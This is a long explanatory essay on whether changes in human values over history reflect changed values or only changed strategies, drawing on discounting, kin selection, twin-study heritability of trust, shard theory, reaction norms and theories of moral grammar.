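# Genes, culture and human values: does value drift change what people want or only their strategy?

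## The question and where it came from

A forager who comes home without food relies on her cousins and a few dozen other people she has known all her life. A city dweller buying dinner hands her payment card to a shopkeeper she doesn't know, and he gives her the food before the money reaches him. She may also feel loyal to a nation of millions, nearly all of them strangers. What explains the difference? Perhaps the city dweller cares about things that mean nothing to the forager. Perhaps she cares about the same things but gives strangers more weight. Or perhaps she wants only what the forager wants, for herself and her family, but lives among banks, courts and shops that make trusting strangers an easy way to get it.

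The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because foragers also had some dealings with outsiders. Live Science's *Why We 'Play Nice' With Strangers* gives the usual picture, in which people spent much of their ancestral history in small communities where everyone knew everyone. UC Santa Barbara's *Banking on Strangers* describes the work of the anthropologists Pisor and Gurven, who think that groups have helped each other through shortages throughout history and prehistory, which gave foragers a reason to make friends outside the group. Still, foragers' way of life did not depend on hundreds of people they could not name.

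A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their children. A meme, or cultural variant, is a belief, norm or practice that people acquire from other people and pass on. A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people back with approval and disapproval, such as the rule that a shopkeeper does not copy the card. Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in 1976. According to the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, he complained that his colleagues always wanted to trace human behaviour back to biological advantage. He thought that once ideas begin to evolve, their evolution need not benefit the genes. *Embodiment versus Memetics* describes memetics, the theory that grew from this, as the view that ideas can develop without anyone understanding or steering the process.

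A value is something a person wants for its own sake, not only for what it brings. An instrumental value, such as money, is something she wants because it helps her get something else. A parameter is a setting she uses in applying a value. For example, someone who values relieving suffering must still decide how much a stranger's suffering counts compared with her sister's. A strategy is a way of acting that she chooses to reach ends she already has. Biologists also use the word for any inherited or learned pattern of behaviour that spreads because of its effects, whether or not anyone intends them. Value drift is change over time in what a person or population values, whatever the cause. Despite the name, the change need not be random.

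### Goetz's question about time

The distinction between values and parameters comes from Phil Goetz's *Values vs. parameters* (2011), a short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Goetz asked about time discounting, which means giving good and bad things less weight the later they come. He wanted to know whether a person's discount rate is one of her values or a setting for applying them. He had in mind the proposal in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Extrapolating human values in this way requires knowing which things count as values.

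Economists usually model time discounting with a constant rate. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts that Paul Samuelson proposed this for simplicity. At 5% a year, each year of delay multiplies an outcome's weight by 0.95, so an outcome *t* years away has a weight of 0.95 to the power *t*. Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* (2008) calculates that the weight after a century is about 0.006, which makes saving one person from torture today worth the torture of 168 people a hundred years from now. At the same rate, one life in 1600 would be worth more than 1.2 billion lives in 2008. Yudkowsky did not object to preferring a dollar today because of inflation, forgone investments or the chance of a disaster in between. He objected to caring less about later people even after accounting for those reasons, and compared it to racial discrimination.

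Yudkowsky wanted to keep human values but drop time discounting, although humans plainly seem to discount. Goetz found this odd, because it makes sense only if discounting is not itself one of those values. Yet readers of his previous post, *Rationalists don't care about the future*, had treated discounting as part of a person's values. In that post Goetz imagined a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light, so that the good it enjoys grows roughly with the square of time, while its discounting halves the weight of that good every ten years. The discounting eventually outweighs the growth. Goetz's figures for the simplest case have two quantities the wrong way round: he gives the first ten years nearly 97% of the total value, but his integral gives them about 3%. Even with this corrected, the far future counts for very little, since about 99% of the total falls within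 the first 120 years or so, and everything after the first thousand years comes to some two parts in 10²⁷. Many readers answered that if Goetz cared about the far future, then his utility function (the numerical scale that ranks outcomes by how much he wants them) did not discount in this way.

Goetz offered a rule of thumb for sorting such cases, which is that anything mathematically wrong is an error and cannot be a value. He counted every form of discounting as an error except discounting at a constant rate and not discounting at all, because the other forms can make a person reverse her preferences just by waiting. Suppose she divides the worth of a prize by one plus the number of years until it arrives, and must choose between a prize of 10 in 2010 and a prize of 14 in 2011. In 2008 they are worth 3.3 and 3.5 to her, so she would pay a little to secure the later one. In 2009 they are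 worth 5 and 4.7, so she would pay again to switch back. With a constant rate, each passing year raises both values by the same proportion, so their order never changes.

The rule excludes less than it seems to. One commenter under the post pointed out that a person could discount by calendar date instead of by distance from the present, on any curve she liked, and would never reverse a preference. Even without that loophole, the rule allows both a constant rate and no discounting at all, and passing it does not make something a value. Wei Dai, another participant, asked what a "value parameter" was. Goetz replied that it was something a person has to set to implement her values, and admitted that he did not know how she sets it. A more formal objection in the thread treated a person's values as a function *f*(*p*, *U*), where *U* is the state of the universe and *p* is the setting. Anyone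 can fold the setting into the function and write *F*(*U*) instead, so being unsure about *p* is the same as being unsure what one values. How far any test can distinguish the setting from the values is discussed later.

Later work in economics and philosophy offers two more accounts of time discounting. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models agents who are perfectly patient but can forecast later events only through noisy mental simulations. These agents sensibly adjust their estimates towards what they expected beforehand, so they choose as if they discounted the future. A person's discount curve may therefore reflect poor foresight rather than how much she cares about the future. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen grants that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero for pure time preference, but argues that they may have overlooked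 partiality between generations. If he is right, a person may favour nearer generations much as she favours her own children, which would make discounting look much more like a value.

### From time to distance

Goetz connected time discounting to genes and culture by comparing it with spatial discounting, which means giving less weight to others the further away, or the less related, they are. He wrote that people who want to eliminate time discounting do so in the same way and for the same reasons as people who want to eliminate spatial discounting. In his view, both groups take an ethical code that evolved to help agents spread their own genes and apply it without favoring any particular set of genes. A forager who puts her cousins first is using the code as it evolved. Someone who thinks that a child on another continent matters as much as her own nephew still has the code's concern for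 others, but without the bias toward those who are nearby or related to her.

Psychologists measure something close to this under the name of social discounting, which Ishii and Eisen (2018), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting*, describe as the decline of generosity with social distance. A participant ranks people by how close they are to her, with 1 for the closest, and says how much money she would give up for the person at each rank. *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women* gives the standard formula:

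*v* = *V* / (1 + *k*(*D* − 1))

Here *D* is the rank, *V* is the amount she would give up for the person closest to her, and *v* is the amount she would give up for the person at rank *D*. The clearest example of a parameter is *k*, which is how steeply her generosity falls with rank. *What Makes You Generous?*, a study of Chinese participants, estimates *k* at about 0.044 for people who grew up in the countryside and 0.074 for people who grew up in cities. At these values, the rural group would give up about 19% of *V* for someone at rank 100, a distant acquaintance at most, and the urban group about 12%. The two groups did not differ in *V*.

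That is the reverse of what the forager and the city dweller would suggest, since here the city upbringing goes with the steeper fall. Other comparisons don't show a consistent pattern either. In *Generalizability is not optional*, American undergraduates gave less as social distance grew, even after the analysis allowed for kinship and need, but social distance had no such independent effect in a Bangladeshi sample. *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* compared French and Chinese students and found that the Chinese students gave more to close family, while the two groups treated people outside the family alike. A single number for steepness can therefore hide whether people differ in how much they care about relatives or about everyone else. A population's curve could flatten because people care more about strangers or because they care less about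 cousins. These tasks also measure giving, mostly to people the giver knows, rather than the trust needed to hand a card to an unknown shopkeeper.

### The reply

One commenter, whose name is missing from the stored text of the thread, extended Goetz's comparison to history. The commenter thought that people drop spatial discounting for memetic rather than genetic reasons, and that dropping it is advantageous. As evidence, the comment cited the triumph of individualistic nations over collectivist tribes. The commenter called trusting strangers as a hunter-gatherer trusts his cousins "a good strategy for conquering the world", even if it may sound like a pious platitude. The commenter also guessed that most value drift will consist of memetic strategies replacing genetic ones, in which case talk of values and parameters "may not make a whole lot of sense".

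Other readers objected that nobody who felt about strangers as they do about their cousins would want to conquer them. The commenter replied that the remark was about nationalism, a feeling of relatedness to everyone who shares one's nationality, whatever their genes, and not about unity with all mankind. When someone mentioned that past conquerors habitually killed their relatives, the commenter dismissed Alexander as predating nationalism and asked whether British shopkeepers should have gone around executing each other.

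This clarification changes the claim more than the commenter acknowledged. A nationalist still discounts by distance, but mostly at the national border. He gives a fellow citizen 500 miles away nearly as much weight as a neighbour, while a foreigner just across the border may get very little. That is far from the impartial ethics Goetz was writing about, so evidence that national loyalty wins wars is not evidence that impartial concern for everyone does.

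The reply does not separate three claims, about origin, success and description, any of which could be true while the others are false. The claim about origin is that people came to extend trust and loyalty beyond kin and acquaintances through learning, not genetic change. Evidence that trust follows upbringing when upbringing and descent differ would support this claim, as would evidence that trust shifts within a few generations, too fast for genes to have changed much. The study that Live Science reports is relevant because it links fairness towards strangers to markets and world religions. It also challenges a rival account, in which people treat strangers well because they mistakenly apply habits that evolved for kin, without having had to learn a new norm.

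The claim about success is that groups with the wider loyalty outcompete groups without it. To support it, one would have to show that groups with this loyalty grew, lasted or were imitated, and that they did so because of it. Where the loyalty came from doesn't matter here, since people can learn a habit that ruins them. "Individualistic nations" also had more people, better weapons and more money than the "collectivist tribes" they defeated, so a list of victories alone doesn't show whether they won because of their wider loyalty or because of these other advantages.

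The remaining claim, about description, is what makes the subject difficult. It holds that the whole change is a swap of strategies, so it makes little sense to ask whether values or parameters moved. Records of who learned what from whom, or of who beat whom, cannot establish this. A loyalty may have spread because it wins wars, and a man who holds it may still love his country for its own sake. Whose strategy it was, if anyone's, is a separate question. The evidence has to come from what individual people want, and their own statements are an uncertain guide to that. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* imagines Masha, a woman who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. She sincerely disavows the rules, but she still divides the Sabbath from the other days when she plans her week.

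## What genes contribute, and what heritability does not show

The commenter who answered Goetz described memetic strategies replacing genetic ones but never said what the genetic ones were. Biologists discussing inherited tendencies to help others usually begin with favouring relatives and returning favours.

### Relatives and returned favours

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. A gene that inclines a woman to help her sister can spread even if she has fewer children as a result, because her sister may carry a copy of it. By Hamilton's rule, such a gene spreads when

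*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. Suppose a forager who shares food loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 3. If the recipient is her sister, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the cost, so selection favours sharing. If the recipient is her cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, so selection favours keeping the food. The cousin would have to gain more than 8 units for selection to favour sharing.

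Hamilton's rule concerns which inherited behaviours spread, not what the helper wants. A forager doesn't calculate relatedness before she feeds her sister. She may love her sister for her own sake, in which case her sister's welfare is one of her values, even though biologists describe the behaviour as an evolutionary strategy. She doesn't need to detect shared genes either. Hamilton came to doubt that animals have an inborn sense of relatedness that guides how they treat each other. Mammals mostly seem to treat those they grew up with as kin, which works because the young in one nest usually are kin. An adopted child can benefit from the same tendency. How closely human kinship follows descent remains in dispute. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that people sort kin into near and distant without regard to blood, and Martin Daly and colleagues replied that no society does so.

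Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that selection can favour helping a non-relative who is likely to help in return. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and the returned favour raises it by 3, the helper gains on average whenever the chance of getting the favour back is better than one in three. This works best among people who meet often and remember who cheated, as in a forager camp, and much less well between a city dweller and a shopkeeper she will never see again.

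### The twin method

Hamilton's and Trivers's arguments concern what selection could have favoured. Researchers mostly compare twins to find out how far genes account for differences between living people. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The method divides the differences between people into three parts that add up to 1. The genetic part, *a*², is the heritability. The part due to the home the twins share is *c*². The rest is *e*², which includes experiences that only one twin had and measurement error.

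Both kinds of twins share a home, but fraternal twins have only half the genetic resemblance. Their scores should therefore correlate as follows:

Identical twins: *a*² + *c*²

Fraternal twins: ½*a*² + *c*²

Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. The gap of 0.20 is half of *a*², so *a*² is 0.40. Then *c*² is 0.45 − 0.40, or 0.05, and *e*² is 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. In this example, genetic differences are associated with 40% of the variation in scores and the shared home with 5%.

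The calculation depends on several assumptions, which Spörlein, Kristen and Schmidt (2024) set out in *The intergenerational transmission of risk and trust attitudes*. One is that identical twins are not treated more similarly than fraternal twins. If they are, the method counts the extra similarity as genetic and doubles it. For example, if more similar treatment alone raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.40 to 0.45, the method would give a heritability of 0.40 when the true value was 0.30. Spörlein and colleagues think the assumption holds for a wide variety of traits. The estimate can also rise if the effects of genes depend on one another or if children seek out surroundings that suit their genes.

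Assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners like themselves, lowers the estimate. If trusting people marry trusting people, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. Spörlein and colleagues correct for this by setting the shared fraction to 0.5 + 0.5 × heritability × the correlation between partners. With a heritability of 0.4 and partners who correlate at 0.3, fraternal twins share 56% of the relevant genes instead of 50%. The gap of 0.20 in the example then implies an *a*² of about 0.45, and *c*² disappears. Partners resemble each other genetically on some traits. *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history of assortative mating* compares some 47,000 couples on polygenic indices, which are scores that add up the small effects of many DNA variants. The partners' indices correlated at 0.14 for education and 0.07 for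 height.

In comparisons of parents with children, or of cousins, the effect of what parents teach can be mistaken for genetic inheritance, because parents pass on their way of life along with their genes, as *We still do not understand family resemblance* points out. In a twin study, most of this effect should appear in *c*², because twins who grow up together get much the same teaching whether they are identical or fraternal. Researchers can add cultural transmission to their models, and *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes models from the 1970s that did so. But a twin study supplies only two correlations, which is just enough to work out *a*² and *c*². Any further unknown requires data on other relatives or another assumption.

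### Values, politics and trust

Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies and, according to Spörlein and colleagues, found an average heritability of about 0.3 for social values. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites seven publications as evidence that adults' ideological preferences are substantially heritable. Couples often share their politics, which by itself would make twin studies underestimate the genetic contribution.

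Estimates for trust vary much more. Spörlein and colleagues used a German study of twins aged around 17 and 23, who rated their agreement with statements such as "In general, one can trust people." They estimated heritability at 49% in a sample of 1,965 and 43% in a sample of 4,012 that included single-parent families and in which missing answers were filled in statistically. The shared home accounted for none of the variation in the smaller sample and 5% in the larger one. Earlier German research had found that trusting parents tend to have trusting children and had attributed this mainly to upbringing. When Spörlein and colleagues added the parents' own trust to their model, it was the genetic part that shrank, so they concluded that the resemblance between parents and children is mostly genetic.

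Yet Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014) found virtually no genetic influence on trust among just over a thousand Dutch participants. In contrast, *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* estimates heritability at 57% for trust in people generally and 51% for trust in friends. These estimates include the effects of genes that depend on one another; the additive part was only 35% and 14%. When the study analysed the participants' DNA, common variants accounted for 13% and 12% of the heritability, or about 7% and 6% of the differences between the adolescents. Differences in measurement may explain some of the variation in results, since no two of the questionnaire studies reviewed in the adolescent study asked the same questions.

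A few researchers have measured what people do with money instead of what they say. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* reports the results of Cesarini and colleagues, who had twins play the game in the United States and Sweden. The American twins' choices correlated at 0.13 for identical pairs and 0.07 for fraternal pairs, and the estimated heritability was 10%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 21%. The Swedish correlations were 0.25 and 0.01. Doubling that gap would give a heritability of 48%, but under the simple model heritability cannot exceed the identical twins' correlation, which is 0.25. Cesarini and colleagues' own estimate for Sweden was 20%, with an interval from 3% to 38%. These results support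 some genetic influence on how people play, but they are too imprecise to give more than a rough idea of its size.

Even a precise heritability estimate for trust would not settle whether people inherit values. Someone who agrees that people can be trusted is predicting how they will behave, perhaps because her neighbours have always been honest. A player who sends money to a stranger in a trust game may care about the stranger or may just expect a profit. Twin studies of trust therefore mix people's values with their beliefs and strategies.

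### Estimates from DNA

Geneticists can now estimate heritability without twins. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a British research database, none of whom were close relatives. The method tests whether pairs of people who are slightly more alike genetically are also more alike in their traits. Across 34 traits, DNA accounted for 28% of the differences between people on average, from 7.5% for number of children to 71% for height. On average, this was about 88% of the heritability the team estimated by comparing relatives in the same database.

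None of the 34 traits was a value, a political attitude or trust. The closest were neuroticism, at 19%, and education, at 35%. The estimate for education was too high until the team corrected for where in Britain people were born, because both genes and schooling vary by place.

Geneticists disagree about how to read these results. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* observes that both sides think the study has settled their argument but disagree about how. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Sasha Gusev compares it with studies of 14 traits each in Iceland and in data from the genetic testing company 23andMe. Three methods gave an average heritability of about 30%. Comparing relatives in the Icelandic and 23andMe data gave about 41%, and Gusev attributes much of the gap to surroundings that relatives share. If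 values behaved like the average trait in those studies, a heritability of 0.3 from comparing relatives would fall to about 0.22.

These estimates might fall further if researchers compared siblings, which removes many of the differences between families, including differences in wealth and upbringing that correlate with genes. *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?* reports estimates from such data of 7% for education and 2% for individual income, though the income estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. Twin and pedigree studies had put income-related measures at 40–50%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the sibling estimates rest mainly on common variants and miss some of the effect of rare ones. In *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that sibling comparisons typically cut the link between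 polygenic scores and traits by more than half, but find that they generally fail to isolate the effect of a person's own genes. The evidence therefore supports some genetic influence on values and trust much better than it supports any particular percentage.

### Can genes specify a value?

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that genes supply fairly simple reward circuits and learning builds nearly everything else in human values. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this comes close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. He pointed out that values which differ between people, including abstract political, religious and moral ones, are moderately heritable, while growing up in the same home explains little of the difference. He also argued that if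 learning took over from a few inborn rewards, heritability should fall as children grow up. It often rises instead. One review put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood.

Turner's case for shard theory starts from how a brain develops. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he asks how genes could make someone afraid of death. A child has to learn the concept of death, and the cells that store it differ in location and wiring from one brain to another. Her genes were in place before she learned it, so they cannot contain instructions to connect those particular cells to fear. The nerves from the eye, however, run along predictable paths, so genes could build a circuit that detects a cute face and produces a reward. Turner concludes that genes cannot directly detect that someone is thinking about her family, about cheating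 on a partner or about another person's status.

Genes could get around this if concepts formed in roughly the same place in every brain, because genes could then specify the place. Turner answered that the brains of people blind from birth develop a markedly different layout, so a circuit connected to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it. If people cared about others because of that circuit, those born blind would care much less or not at all. Turner did not treat this as proof. He first gave a chance of under 4% that evolution had produced a way to detect thoughts about other people, raised his figure to 8% for several such mental events after a conversation with a colleague, and later cut it to 3%.

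Miller replied that the same reasoning would show that genes cannot build a spine or a heart. Evolution doesn't have to copy a finished organ's design back into DNA. Genetic variants change how a body grows, and those that work better become more common. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that let them detect predators behind them, so they can avoid death without any concept of it. Another participant, Charlie, thought that Miller had answered a claim about development as if it were a claim about evolution. Turner accepted that evolution could select for people who avoid dying, but asked what the genes then do. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but nobody is born afraid of dying in the abstract, or wanting dollar bills.

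Commenters on Turner's post suggested ways genes might do this. One proposed that a crude inborn circuit could respond to something that usually accompanies the target, and that a learned circuit could gradually take over. The commenter's example was imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to a moving thing it sees early in life, normally its mother, though it can be a person. Another argued that bodies regulated hunger, danger and mating long before complex brains evolved, so genes could attach goals to those older signals. Turner doubted that this would do much to explain love for one's family, but he also found that love less puzzling, because at least some relatives are usually close enough to see, hear and touch.

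That fits what biologists found about kin. A forager who tends to become attached to whoever is around her in childhood will usually end up caring about her cousins, and she needs no inborn concept of a cousin to do so. She may also become attached to people who are not relatives.

The heritability figures are weaker evidence against shard theory than Miller supposed. Pope replied that he roughly guessed genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values. He said shard theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict a particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain had shaped the theory, explained why heritability could rise with age even if people learn their values. He imagined Alice, whose inborn rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears those ideas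 during her sheltered childhood. When she encounters them as an adult, she likes them. An identical twin with the same rewards would probably come to like them too. A twin study would therefore find her attitude heritable, even though nothing in her genes refers to authoritarianism.

Miller's evidence counts against the view that different homes explain most differences in values, but Pope and Turner had not claimed that. By the end of the exchange, Turner accepted that evolution could favour genes that tend to produce people who care more about their own group, and Miller thought the two of them agreed on most points. The remaining question was how specific the inherited part is. Byrnes estimated that describing the inborn rewards would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. He also complained that Pope and Turner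 used "values" for what he would call desires, such as his liking for a particular river. Many such desires are instrumental or passing, so a long list of learned desires doesn't show that people learn what they want for its own sake.

### Shared values, group differences and change over time

Heritability describes differences between people, so it can't show how much genes contribute to what people have in common. Genes build human legs, but nearly everyone has two, and most people with fewer lost one through injury or illness. The heritability of the number of legs is therefore close to zero. If every parent cared equally about her children, the heritability of parental care would also be zero, no matter how strongly genes determined it. Miller knew that behaviour genetics explains variation and not development. But he also held that most fundamental human values are common to most mammals,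 and behaviour genetics can't establish that. The evidence has to come from comparing species and studying how children develop.

Heritability within populations also doesn't show why populations differ. Imagine two towns whose people have the same mix of genes. One has honest courts, and everyone there scores a point higher on trust than they would in the other. Trust could have a heritability of 0.4 within each town, yet genes would contribute nothing to the difference between the towns. The twins in a study usually grow up in one country at one time, so any effect that its schools, laws and religions have on everyone equally doesn't appear in *c*² or *e*². A low figure for the shared home therefore doesn't mean that culture matters little. Turkheimer warns in *Missing Heritability Revisited* against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that researchers are trying to measure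 more accurately.

Height is among the most heritable human traits, but the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years, according to *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (2021). Post-war nutrition varied widely in Japan, and better food made people taller without new genes. Similarly, in *Heritability*, Byrnes distinguishes using family history to guess how someone will turn out from judging whether a change in parenting or society would have any effect.

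Genes can change a population's average too, and animal breeders have an equation for how fast:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and *h*² is the heritability, counting only the additive effects of genes. *S*, which measures selection, is the gap between the average of those who become parents, weighted by how many children they have, and the average of their whole generation. Suppose the heritability of trust is 0.4 and more trusting people have enough extra children to make *S* 0.1 standard deviations. Average trust then rises by 0.04 standard deviations per generation, or 0.12 after three generations (roughly 75 years). If half the population agreed at the start that most people can be trusted, about 55% would agree at the end. If the true heritability is only 0.2, the change is half as large.

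Attitudes can move much faster than that. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% did in 2021. If approval reflects an underlying attitude that follows a bell curve, the average moved by about 3.3 standard deviations in 63 years. At 0.04 standard deviations per generation, selection would need more than 80 generations, or about 2,000 years, to move it that far. Some people who told Gallup they approved may only have learned what to say, so the polls don't prove that people's values changed. But genetic change could account for only a tiny part of the shift.

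The argument from speed weakens over longer periods. People began to farm about 400 generations ago, and selection at the same steady rate since then would have moved a trait's average by 16 standard deviations. Selection on a single attitude is unlikely to have kept the same direction and strength for so long, but even a small fraction of that shift would be a large change. The speed of the change therefore does not by itself rule out a genetic contribution to the difference between the forager and the city dweller.

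## Inherited dispositions with settings fixed by circumstance

Genes could help explain why the city dweller treats strangers differently from the forager, even if the two women have the same genes. Both may have inherited one rule that sets how much strangers count according to how dangerous or poor their surroundings are. In that case, people's values could have stayed the same through history while only the settings changed.

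Biologists call a rule of this kind a reaction norm. It describes which traits one set of genes produces in which environment, and it has nothing to do with social norms. Buchanan and Powell give the example of water fleas in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if the water they develop in contains chemical traces of predators, so two fleas with the same genes can grow quite different bodies. This armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water is better off without it.

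The formula for social discounting, in which *k* is how steeply generosity falls with social distance, can illustrate a reaction norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone inherits the rule

*k* = 0.01 + 0.01*T*

where *T* is how much danger she faced as a child, on a scale from 0 to 10. A woman who grew up somewhere safe (*T* = 1) has a *k* of 0.02. Someone at rank 100 is 99 ranks beyond the person closest to her, so she would give him 1/(1 + 99 × 0.02), or about 34%, of what she would give that closest person. A woman with the same genes who grew up in a war (*T* = 9) has a *k* of 0.10 and would give about 9%. If peace returned, the next generation of children would grow up as generous as the first woman. But no childhood, however safe or dangerous, could push the figure above about 50% or below about 8%. So if values are fixed and circumstances set the parameters, people should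 change when conditions change, change back when conditions do, and stay within a limited range.

### Evoked and transmitted culture

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides applied this reasoning to culture in general with a thought experiment, which Boyd and Richerson recount in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*. In it, jukeboxes all over the world have the same records and the same program, which picks a record to suit local conditions. Every jukebox in Brazil plays one tune and every jukebox in England plays another. A visitor might take the tunes for local traditions, although no jukebox has copied its neighbours. A jukebox shipped from England to Brazil would change its tune on arrival. Tooby and Cosmides called such differences evoked culture. Transmitted culture is what people acquire from one another, as when an English immigrant to Brazil learns Portuguese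 from people who speak it.

Many traditions combine inherited dispositions with social learning. In *Beyond nature versus culture*, Nettle (2024) argues that the two are compatible, since people are open to social influence only because they evolved mechanisms for it. Boyd and Richerson give the example of the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, who believe in malevolent ghosts. A Fang child has to hear about ghosts from other people. But once she knows that ghosts have minds, nobody needs to tell her that they can see and want things, because she already expects that of anything with a mind.

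Boyd and Richerson doubt that evoked culture can account for the more elaborate things people make and do. Sailors and craftsmen improved the ship's compass in small steps over centuries, starting from the polished magnetic spoons of Chinese diviners, and no environment would evoke a compass in someone who had never seen one. They think the same of institutions such as *hxaro*, a system of gift exchange among foragers in southern Africa. Growing up on safe streets might make the city dweller relaxed around strangers, but it could not teach her how to pay by card or give her the banks and courts that make paying safe.

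### A grammar of morals

Linguists developed a detailed version of the idea that people share fixed rules with local settings. Noam Chomsky proposed that children are born with principles common to all human languages and only have to work out the settings of a limited number of parameters from what they hear. One parameter is the order of verb and object, since English speakers say "eat fish" while Japanese speakers say the equivalent of "fish eat". A child needs to hear only a few simple sentences to learn which order her language uses.

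The legal scholar John Mikhail, the psychologist Marc Hauser and the philosopher Susan Dwyer proposed that people acquire morality in a similar way. A universal principle might forbid deliberately killing a protected person, while each society settles who is protected, perhaps all human beings or only its own members. The forager and the city dweller would then follow the same rule against killing and differ only in whether it covers strangers.

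Mikhail and Hauser drew much of their evidence from stories about a runaway trolley. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one. Most also think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley, even though this also kills one person and saves five. Few can state a principle that distinguishes the two cases. Mikhail inferred that people unconsciously apply a principle, roughly that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. They do this much as speakers follow rules of grammar they could not state. Dwyer pointed out that young children distinguish moral rules from conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to school, although adults rarely explain the difference.

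If a moral grammar had ten parameters with two options each, it would allow only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, moralities, which would limit how far values could drift. But the parameter for who is protected has far more than two options, since a society can draw the line around almost any group. The more freely societies can draw that line, the fewer moralities the universal principle rules out.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz raised this kind of objection. He doubted that all societies share any substantive rule against harm, since some have approved of headhunting and gladiatorial combat. He also did not think that children need inborn moral rules, because parents constantly correct them by punishing them or showing anger and disappointment. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, also rejects a universal moral grammar and cites Prinz's view that biological predispositions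 do not amount to moral rules until culture elaborates them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny added that children also learn morality from stories, gossip and arguments. He thought that moral judgement is much more open to reflection than grammar is. Someone can reason their way out of the belief that a stranger's life matters less, but not out of hearing "fish the eat" as bad English.

Chandra Sripada proposed a weaker kind of inheritance, in which people are born with preferences and aversions that make some norms easier to accept than others, so those norms tend to spread and last. This would explain why similar norms appear in many societies, without assuming a fixed set of options. It also leaves much more room for values to change, because a society could adopt a norm that few people find natural if it taught and enforced the norm hard enough.

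### From an aversion to a taboo

The taboo on sex between siblings, which Cofnas examines, looks like a good case for an inherited rule. In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that people evolved to feel a sexual aversion to those they lived with as small children, who are usually their siblings, and that the taboo grew out of this aversion. Some of the best evidence for the aversion comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her with their son as his future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often, but he found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction where the husband was at least nine years older.

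Even if the aversion is real, it differs from the taboo in two ways. The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that they apply to different people. The taboo covers a brother and sister raised apart, who should feel no aversion, but not unrelated children raised together, who should feel it. Wolf added that the aversion concerns a person's own conduct, while the taboo concerns everyone's. A woman who doesn't want to sleep with her brother has no obvious reason to care what other brothers and sisters do. A widespread desire doesn't reliably produce a norm in its favour either. People everywhere tend to favour their relatives, yet Cofnas notes that many societies, including all nomadic foragers, forbid some kinds of favouritism towards them.

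The philosopher Neven Sesardic answered Williams by suggesting that people misread the source of their own feelings. Someone who feels averse to her brother thinks "he is my brother" rather than "he is a person I lived with when I was three", so the taboo follows that category. Cofnas objects that "brother" may be the obvious category only because societies already had norms about brothers and sisters. Sesardic's suggestion also does not explain why she would condemn other people.

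Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel looked for a link between sexual aversion to childhood peers and moral condemnation of sex between them. They surveyed people raised on Israeli kibbutzim (collective farms), where unrelated children of the same age ate, slept and washed together, and asked them to rank ten acts from most wrong (1) to least wrong (10). Those who had spent longer with peers of the opposite sex ranked sex between peers as slightly more wrong, and their own aversion accounted for the connection. But the average rank for sex between peers was 8.86, less wrong than speeding on the highway (6.66) or sex between siblings (3.76). In another survey, Lieberman and Lobel asked directly how wrong sex between peers was and found no significant effect of time spent together. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai questioned whether the aversion exists. Just over half of the former kibbutz children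 they interviewed recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and almost none recalled aversion.

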